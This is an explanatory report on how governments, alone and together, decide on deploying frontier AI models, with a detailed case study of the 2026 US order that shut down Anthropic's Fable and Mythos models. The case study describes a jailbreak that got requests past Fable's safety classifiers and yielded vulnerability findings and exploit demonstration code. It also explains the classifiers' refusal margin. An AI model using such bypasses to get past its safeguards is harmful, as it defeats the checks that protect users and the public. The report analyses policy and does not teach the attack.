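# How Several Governments Can Make Fast Joint Decisions on Deploying Frontier AI

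## What do governments decide when they decide on a frontier AI model?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known are OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, which write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A deployment decision determines who may use such a model and when. Such decisions include releasing, limiting, delaying, suspending or restoring a model, and sharing it with chosen users. Until 2026, companies made almost all of these decisions themselves. In June of that year, the White House asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold its next model, GPT-5.6, from the general public. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

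People in dozens of countries use the same few models, so one government's decision affects people far outside its borders. The affected governments have no body for making these decisions together.

### What makes a model "frontier"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses "general-purpose AI" to mean AI that can perform many kinds of task. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of data to produce its weights, a long list of numbers. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but running a finished one requires only a copy of its weights and enough computers, which determines much of what governments can and cannot do.

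"Frontier" is a relative term. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, uses it for models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones, and calls this a moving benchmark. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for the US Congress by Harris and Cho, uses it for "the most advanced foundation models". Under either definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones have arrived.

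A rule needs a fixed threshold for which models it covers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), leaves that threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, who is to set it using a classified test of cyber capabilities. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "frontier", since a model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking could be at the frontier and still fall outside the order.

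### From the laboratory to the open internet

Companies often use a new model internally before they release it, to write code, produce training data and evaluate other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos, the company's strongest model for cybersecurity, widely in the later stages of its development. Governments see little of this internal use. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal use, and the EU's code of practice asks them to describe how they have used a model. Charnock and colleagues object that neither text specifies what information about internal use a developer must give. The law may cover more than the reporting does, because the legal survey in *AI Behind Closed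 Doors* (2025) found that "deploy" can usually be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly include internal use.

The company next offers the model to selected partners, and at this stage it knows who every customer is. Anthropic first offered Mythos to a small group under Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme, and OpenAI runs a similar consortium called Daybreak.

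The next stage is the public hosted service. Anyone can use the model through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers that the developer or its cloud supplier controls, so the provider can still cut off access.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download them. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since the developer tends to withhold the training code and data. Developers do not have to go through the stages in order, and many never publish weights. Some options fall between the stages, such as letting customers adjust a hosted model.

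A government can step in at any of these stages, but it has much more time at some than at others. Before release, it can approve a model or delay it for testing. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary arrangement in which federal agencies get access to a model up to 30 days before the developer's other trusted partners do. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release typically follows partner access, so it can come more than 30 days after agencies get the model.

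A government can also limit who uses a model. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 for about 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported. Twelve days later, after more tests and meetings, the administration cleared the model for wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Suspension is far quicker. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, so it affected both the public service and some use inside the company.

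Restoring a model took much longer than suspending it. Reuters reported in *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) that more than 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks. The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. This delay is to be expected, since officials can suspend a model on suspicion but want some evidence that the problem is under control before they restore it.

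Sharing models with allies has no deadline of its own. In early July, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, Anthropic and the administration were continuing with a plan to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing. The European Commission was still talking to Anthropic about access to Mythos. By October the administration had finished its framework for frontier models but had not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments.

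### What can a government take back?

After releasing a hosted model, the provider can still tighten the safety filters, close individual accounts, watch for patterns of abuse or shut the whole service down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts this with open-weight release, after which the provider has none of these controls. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never take them back, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Download sites can remove a dangerous model, which stops casual users, but anyone who has already saved a copy can keep it, change it and pass it on.

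Solicitors Journal (2026) compares frontier models with strong encryption, which the US government tried to hold back with export controls in the 1990s. The attempt failed because encryption software was soon freely available around the world. The journal argues that frontier models differ for now, because most are services that a provider can withdraw and they usually need a data centre to run.

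The two possible mistakes, approving a dangerous model and refusing a safe one, therefore carry very different prices. Some invented numbers make this plain. Say that a dangerous model does 10 units of harm a day, that a safe one brings 1 unit of benefit a day, and that 30 days of testing would settle which of the two a new model is. Holding back a safe model for those 30 days wastes 30 units. Approving a dangerous hosted model costs 50 units, if the authorities notice and switch it off within five days. With *p* as the probability that the model is dangerous, immediate approval is the better bet as long as

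50*p* < 30(1 − *p*),

which means as long as *p* stays below 37.5%. If the developer publishes the weights, the harm continues until the world's defences catch up. Should that take 1,000 days, the mistake costs 10,000 units, and immediate approval makes sense only while *p* is below about 0.3%. Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic: developers should set the warning levels in their tests more conservatively for open weights.

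The speed of joint decisions also affects this calculation. If several governments must agree before anyone switches off the hosted model, and agreeing takes 15 more days, the harm rises to 200 units and the acceptable probability falls to 13%. A group of governments that is slow to suspend a model therefore has good reason to take longer to approve one.

The contrast between hosted and open-weight models is less sharp in practice. Switching off a hosted model does not undo crimes already committed with it. Thieves could also steal its weights, and it would then be as impossible to recall as a published model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly documented such a theft by December 2025, though data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers. Open-weight models, meanwhile, are not equally usable by everyone who can download them.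 Tse and colleagues note that the largest ones need so much computing power and skill that the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication if they target the right chokepoints.

A refusal also loses value over time. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. If that gap holds and a government keeps a hosted model off the market for a year, a comparable open-weight model may be available online before the year ends, perhaps from a developer the government has no authority over.

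### Judging, deciding and executing

Approving or blocking a frontier AI model involves three separate acts. Somebody judges the evidence about what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and what might go wrong. Somebody decides what to do about it, and somebody carries out the decision, which for a hosted model means changing who can log in.

For GPT-5.6, different organizations did each of these. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. The National Cyber Director's office and the science and technology office, both part of the White House, asked OpenAI to limit the launch. OpenAI did so, partly through Amazon's cloud platform.

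It is harder to tell who decided on each customer, so a foreign government with an objection would have had little idea where to send it. OpenAI wrote in its announcement only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Altman told his staff that the government was approving the partners, but a White House official denied to CNBC that the White House gives approvals at all (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

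Test results seldom settle whether a government should approve a model, though it is easy to confuse judging a model with deciding on it. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, every approval involves a choice about how much remaining risk to accept. Two governments can agree with everything in a test report and still choose differently.

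A government can also assess a model without deciding whether it may be released. The UK's state-backed AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in the late summer of 2026. A few days later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access, ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute depends on developers' goodwill even to assess a model.

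Execution can change what a decision covers. The June order applied only to foreign nationals. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for Americans as well.

### One model, fifty countries

Suppose a company in Country A develops a model called Tern. The model runs on servers in Country B, and people in fifty countries use it. A banking supervisor in one of those fifty, Country C, notices that thieves are using Tern to break into payment systems.

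Country C has the best evidence because it has the victims, the computer logs and perhaps a testing institute that can repeat the attack. But it has no authority over the developer. It can forbid its own banks to use Tern, but that will not stop thieves elsewhere from using it.

Country A can order the company to cut off everyone, only foreigners, or nobody. Its officials may know of the attack only from a message in which C expressed concern.

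Country B can order the data centre to disconnect the machines. This is fast but crude, and B probably knows less about Tern than either of the others. The company might also restart the model on servers in a fourth country by the weekend.

To act together, these governments need an **approval chain**, the sequence of offices or governments that must agree before a decision takes effect. For Tern, it might run from C's testing institute to A's commerce ministry and then B's. Each approval takes time, and a single government can require several.

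A **veto** is one member's power to block a decision alone. Its effect depends on what the members are asked to agree to. If A and B must both agree to suspend Tern, either can keep the model running, but if both must agree to keep it in service, either can turn it off.

The **default** is what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Suppose A and B have until midnight to decide, and B's minister is on a flight. If the default is to keep Tern on, the thieves are protected for another night. If the default is to turn it off, fifty countries lose a service. With a hosted model, the governments can reverse either outcome the next morning. But when a model's weights are about to go online, the governments can still decide the next day only if the default is to delay the release.

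They could instead agree beforehand on a **lead nation**, a state that decides on behalf of the group, usually after consulting it. Country A is the natural candidate, since the developer must obey its laws. But A collects the taxes that Tern brings in, while the losses are falling on C. The United States was not a lead nation in June 2026, because no group of states had given it the role. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios soon afterwards that trusted partners should be part of the process and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

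## Who can approve, delay or stop a model today?

As of December 2026, three authorities have legal power to keep a frontier model from its users. The US Department of Commerce can require an export licence, though several lawyers doubt that the law allows this. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, a power that took effect in August. The Cyberspace Administration of China can refuse to let a company release a chatbot to the Chinese public. None of them has to ask another country first. Most other governments can at best block a service in their own territory.

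### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump's June order sets up a procedure for examining new models but gives no official the power to refuse one. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (the Pentagon) acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build the procedure. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science and technology assistant, and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST.

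The NSA's director first decides how well a model must do on the classified cyber test to count as a "covered frontier model". Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War, but none of them can veto the decision. Commerce is missing from this shorter list, which is odd because it houses the government's main AI testing body and, ten days later, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners.

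A developer may then ask the government whether a new model is covered. If it is, the agencies can have access to it for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's trade secrets. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get the model next. An earlier draft allowed the agencies 90 days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, welcomed the cut because companies could fit 30 days into their other pre-release work. He added that the framework was meant for models with a real jump in cyber capabilities, not for every new version.

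The order does not say what happens after day 30. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump did not define a trusted partner, limit how long partners' early access may last or set a date for public release. A developer and the government could therefore leave a model with a few partners indefinitely. The order also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that Trump had little choice about this because he invoked no statute that could support such a requirement.

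The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer cannot sue if the agencies miss the time limit by keeping its model for 50 days. It can only release the model anyway and see how the government reacts.

The agencies have since written a framework to fill in the details. An official called it final in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner was still asking which models it covers and who may read it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. The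 Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Few developers are likely to decline after what happened to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. In July he warned a House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting the models of any company that stayed outside the order's procedure, S&P Global (2026) reported. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both conclude that the United States now has licensing in practice. Kessler's remark strongly supports that conclusion. Unlike a licensing law, though, the current arrangement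 does not specify what a company must prove.

### The Commerce Department's separate route

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how out of foreign hands, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally an exporter checks whether an item needs a licence and, if so, applies for one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. BIS can also tell a single company, by private letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes these "is informed" letters as a fairly regular tool in the chip trade with China, often followed by a public rule.

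Such a letter is fast because it skips most of the approval chain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS does not have to consult the public first. Kessler told the committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments do not have to sign off either. He said that assessing the risks of models was a job for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, a Commerce agency. Commerce therefore both assessed the models and decided what to do about them, and Anthropic switched them off within hours.

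According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter to Anthropic, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, rested on two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown says these grounds had never before been used for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner in every country.

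### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce assumed that a foreigner who types a question into Fable and gets an answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that is doubtful. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. Users of a hosted model see its answers but not its weights or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not release. Mayer Brown also cites three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export.

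Export law fits the weights much better, as Rozenshtein notes, but the weights stay on the company's servers. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the fault.

One of Commerce's two possible replies concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Commerce could argue that if access lets someone copy the technology, access amounts to release. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The analogy is good but not decisive, because the regulations exempt such programs by name and contain no similar exemption for AI models.

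The other reply is that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes some of what a model writes, such as working attack code. But it would not cover harmless answers, such as a recipe. To justify a total ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

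In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Latham & Watkins reported that the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Critics infer from the bill that BIS lacks this authority today. One chamber's vote is weak evidence of what an older statute means, but the bureau's own advice to industry over many years supports the critics more strongly.

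No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access was restored, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). If Commerce restores access before a judge rules, the question remains unsettled for the next company.

A company that wants to fight such a letter has poor options. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* gives anyone directly harmed by a BIS action 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary, Kessler. He must answer "within a reasonable time", and his decision is final. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he suspends it. These rules do not mention "is informed" letters by name, but if they apply, Anthropic would have had to ask Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his superior.

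Companies can also challenge U.S. export-control decisions in court, but only on narrow grounds. The U.S. Code exempts most export-control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A challenger would therefore have to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The government may show the judge classified evidence that the challenger never sees.

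### Purchasing bans, pledges and bills

The US government can also refuse to buy a company's models. In February and March 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation in late August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the record behind these measures "slim". A purchasing ban does not keep a model from the public, but the dispute gives an idea of how long a legal challenge takes. Six months passed between the first measures and the ruling, about three times as long as the agencies had to build the whole framework for frontier models.

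Six companies signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September, agreeing to internal controls, outside audits and reviews by their boards. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump called it "morally binding". He then created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted in October that Trump did not say what authority the group would have. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December the companies agreed with the group to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for board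 reviews by the end of January. Nothing public suggests that the Force can stop a model if an auditor finds a serious problem.

Several bills would put such a power into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three, each of which would create a new regulator inside Commerce and let the government block dangerous models:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months to start.
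- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, with independent organisations doing the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version centred on public disclosure, risk plans and incident reports, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

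None of these bills is likely to become law soon. Any that the present Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then hold majorities in both chambers, with 56 of 100 seats in the Senate. That is too few to override a veto by the president, who has ruled out federal AI regulation.

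### The European Union

The EU has the clearest written power to stop a model, though that power is not designed to be used quickly. Its AI Act of 2024 gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets that condition, but does not need permission to release it.

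Inside the Commission, the AI Office supervises these models. A panel of independent scientists can send it an alert. The Commission can then demand documents. After consulting a board of member-state representatives, it can also evaluate the model through an API or by inspecting the source code. Under Article 93, it may request that the provider follow the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

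Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk. It doesn't require one before the Commission has a model restricted or recalled, only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore try to move quickly in an emergency, but the act sets no emergency timetable, and officials who expect a lawsuit will want a complete case file first.

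The European Commission's powers under the EU AI Act to investigate developers, restrict models and issue fines have been in force since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties on developers began. The delays that the Commission proposed in November 2025 concerned other parts of the act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

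The act covers models placed on the EU market, so a provider can comply with a recall by blocking only European users. The act also gives the Commission no obvious way to obtain a model that the developer offers only to selected American partners, which helps explain why access to Mythos had to be negotiated in July.

A provider has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

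National regulators have sometimes moved faster under a different law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The authority acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so it needed a privacy violation and could not have stopped a model just for being good at hacking.

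### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has expert testers, but no AI law lets them stop a model. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, examines models under voluntary agreements with their developers. If it finds a serious flaw, it can tell the company and warn ministers. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court to block a service, but Parliament wrote the act to address illegal content and harm to children. In the Tern example, the UK would be in Country C's position because it would have good evidence but nobody it could order to act.

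In China, by contrast, developers must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration before they open any AI service to the public, according to Lawfare, and more than 700 models had completed this process by the end of 2025. Developers apply through the administration's provincial office, which forwards the application to Beijing. The assessment covers political content as well as conventional safety, so other governments cannot learn much about a model's hacking skills from a Chinese approval.

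The Chinese rules, which seven agencies issued together in 2023, also let officials suspend a service that breaks them. If a foreign service breaks them, the Cyberspace Administration can have it blocked inside China. But the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use and do not require approval to publish weights for users abroad, the kind of Chinese release that matters most to other governments.

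### International bodies can consult and test

The G7 is a forum of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part. It has no treaty or permanent staff, and its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers is voluntary. On 17 June 2026, five days after the Commerce letter, G7 members and partner countries met AI executives in Evian, France. The other governments could raise the letter with Trump there, but the G7 has no procedure for overruling him.

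The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI in August 2025. The panel summarises evidence and does not prescribe policy. The Security Council can in principle pass resolutions that bind every member state if it finds a threat to international peace, but the United States and China, home to the leading developers, can each veto them.

The international network of AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, is closest to the technical work. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run tests together. Each member's government still makes its own decisions about models, and the British institute, for one, has no power to stop a model even in the UK.

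| Authority | What it can do | Legal basis | Speed | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Require a licence for foreign access | Export Control Reform Act; use on hosted models disputed | Hours | Under Secretary within 45 days, if the rules apply; narrow grounds in court |
| US agencies under Order 14409 | Test a model and help choose its first partners | Executive order; voluntary | Up to 30 days before partner access | None under the order |
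| European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | AI Act, since 2 August 2026 | No fixed deadline | EU General Court within two months |
| EU data protection authorities | Stop the processing of personal data | General Data Protection Regulation | Immediate in urgent cases | National courts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test and advise | Agreements with developers | Depends on the developer | None needed |
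| Cyberspace Administration of China | Refuse, suspend or block a public service in China | 2023 rules on generative AI | No fixed deadline for the assessment | Administrative review or lawsuit |
| G7, UN panel and dialogue, network of institutes | Consult, report or test | Political agreements and UN resolutions | Usually months | None needed |

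## What happened when one government withdrew two models in June 2026?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos was for the Glasswing partners and had fewer. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both little more than a day after a cabinet secretary heard of a problem, and by 10 p.m. on Friday Anthropic had switched them off for every customer worldwide. The government then took 18 days to lift its order.

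### A quarrel over who had Mythos

Officials had considered export controls against Anthropic some weeks earlier. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first offered Mythos in April to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more US software companies. It later gave the administration a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, which officials approved.

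Anthropic then disclosed that roughly 50 others already had access. Officials told the Washington Post that the company took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecoms firm the officials suspected of ties to China (*How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, carried by The Spokesman-Review). Anthropic quickly cut the firm off. A person close to the company denied that it had withheld a partner's name. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted export controls, but others in the administration urged caution.

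The two sides disagree about when the government first threatened such controls. The White House dates the threat to this episode, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The person close to Anthropic says the company first heard of the threat on 12 June.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

In the week of the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak" in Fable, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding on a call with White House officials scheduled for another purpose, Herrera and Nolan report. The officials sent Jassy to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, and added that the hacking skills of all frontier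 models, including other companies', were a worry. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays a Politico story, gives a slightly different account, in which Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

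Accounts differ on what happened on Friday morning. Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials first tried to reach its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon, and that he joined them about 75 minutes later. Administration officials said they had heard that Amodei was at a wellness retreat, which a company spokesperson called "absolutely false".

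At about 1:15 p.m. Washington time, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. They cited a national security concern but did not explain it, according to people briefed on the discussions who spoke to the New York Times for *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Amodei spoke three times that day with officials including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, and argued that they had misunderstood a narrow problem. The models were still running when the deadline passed at about 2:45.

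Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The restrictions were to last "until further notice".

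The order was about foreigners, but it shut out everyone because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. This effect was apparently intended. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the order probably referred to foreigners because the law available to Commerce covers exports and gives it no power over what Americans use at home.

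The approval chain was short. Bessent, Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met with other senior officials to discuss the model, President Trump authorised the controls, and Lutnick signed the letter. According to The Spokesman-Review, Lutnick had played little part in the earlier debates about Mythos and became involved because the Commerce Department issues export controls. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Kessler, who would probably have heard any appeal, also joined parts of the discussions.

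### Was the evidence strong enough?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the attack demonstration.

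Anthropic also explained why the safeguards had blocked such work. Fable's classifiers are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic had set them to also refuse many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. According to the company, Amazon's method only got requests within that margin past the classifiers.

Officials still had a reason to take a small gap in Fable's filters seriously, because the model behind them was the one Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for the public. A gap there might lead to much worse harm than the same gap in GPT-5.5, and one official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. IAPP, citing Politico, reports that officials felt they had "proof" of a national security problem.

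People outside Anthropic mostly took its side. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading, and Commerce's own testing of Fable had not revealed significant concerns. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report and said the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, which may have affected her view, but many other security experts protested in an open letter that Sunday. Its first signatory, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, compared Fable's withdrawal to "the death penalty" for a speeding ticket.

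Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question of what Amazon had shown. It named the models it tested, so others can repeat the comparison, and officials have not publicly named a capability that only Fable displayed. It is harder to say whether a determined attacker could have gone further with the same method. Anthropic had found no universal jailbreak that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but admitted that somebody would probably find one eventually. That is a reason for caution with every powerful model, and it does not explain why this one had to be withdrawn by 2:45.

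The earlier quarrel, unlike the jailbreak, explains why the order covered Mythos, whose users had access without most of Fable's safeguards and so had no need to bypass them. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised this in the talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Yet officials told the Washington Post that they would lift the controls once Anthropic had accounted for everyone who received Mythos and strengthened Fable's protections. Anthropic therefore seems to have argued about only one of the government's two complaints on Friday afternoon.

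Some critics suspected the shutdown was revenge. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company tried to limit military uses of its models, and the day after the shutdown Hegseth boasted online of having thrown the company out of the building. Officials also accused Anthropic of ignoring the president's executive order on model testing, which was ten days old and had no working procedure yet. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the remedy might be an "attitude fix".

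David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, denied any link to the Pentagon dispute and said that the government had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. Other facts also count against revenge as the main motive. The White House had been repairing relations with the company, and intelligence officials were pursuing a contract to use its models. Two weeks later, the government also restricted OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had just sat beside Trump at a summit. More likely, officials who already distrusted Anthropic readily believed a warning about it and doubted its reply.

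### Eighteen days to reverse one letter

Officials asked Anthropic on Friday morning to send engineers. The engineers met officials by video over the weekend and reached Washington on Sunday night, a delay that officials took as a sign that the company did not see an emergency. The engineers met Commerce staff on Monday 15 June, but by Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal. According to press accounts, the government wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists consider impossible for any current model.

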